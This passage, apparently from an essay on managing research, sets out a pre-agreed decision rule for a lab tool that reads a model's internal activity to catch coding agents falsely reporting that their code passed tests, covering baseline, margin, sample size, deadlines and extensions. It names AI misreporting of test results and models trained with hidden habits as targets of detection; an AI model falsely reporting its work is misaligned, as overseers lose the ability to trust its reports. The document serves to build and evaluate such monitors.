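Suppose a lab plans to build a tool that uses a model's internal activity to detect when a coding agent falsely reports that its code passed its tests. Before starting, the lab agrees on the following rule.

| Part of the rule | What the lab agrees |
|---|---|
| Downstream task | Detect false reports in a set of 1,000 false and 10,000 honest ones, collected by another team and kept from the developers |
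| Baseline | The better of two simpler methods: a linear probe, or a language model that reads the agent's work |
| Margin | Catch at least 5 percentage points more of the false reports than the baseline, with both set to flag 1% of honest reports |
| Date | June 30, six months after the start |
| Who decides | A research manager who did not propose the tool, does not lead the team and would not gain its staff |
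| Extension | Once, for up to six weeks, to fix a specific fault |
| If the tool misses the margin | The staff move to a project named in advance, and write up their results and reusable code |

The margin reflects the extra resources needed to run a complicated tool. If this tool took fewer resources to run than the baseline, matching the baseline's performance might be enough. The other team should put as much effort into tuning the baseline as the developers put into their own method, since a poorly tuned baseline is easy to beat.

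The size of the test also matters. Suppose the tool and the baseline give different answers on 15% of the false reports. With 1,000 false reports, a tool no better than the baseline would almost never pass, and one that is truly 8 points better would almost always pass. With only 100, the first tool would pass about one time in ten, and the second would fail about one time in five.

The lab should write down at the start that a 4.6-point win misses the margin, because Liang's students were most forgiving when a product had nearly met its target. The rule also doesn't depend on how much the lab has spent, so it avoids the error Heath found. The date only sets when the test happens.

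The manager should grant an extension only for a fault that the team would also want corrected if the tool had passed. If someone discovers that 80 of the honest reports carry the wrong label, the lab should fix them and repeat the test. The same applies if the lab's computers were unavailable for a month. A close result, the team's hard work or a tool that is "almost working" is not enough. The team should also write down the result it expects after the fix, so that the manager can compare it with what happens. If a new model in August makes the idea more promising, the team can propose it again as a new project, and the lab can judge it against the alternatives at that time.

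A lab should not expect a technique that needs three years to beat a good baseline in six months. Its first test should be an intermediate result that a sound technique would probably reach by then and a useless one would not. For example, colleagues could train a small model to have a hidden habit and see whether the technique finds it. The lab should also decide in advance how many such tests the technique may fail. If nobody can name an intermediate result worth testing, the lab may still fund the work as a long shot, but it should keep the team small and not rely on the technique to show that any model is safe.
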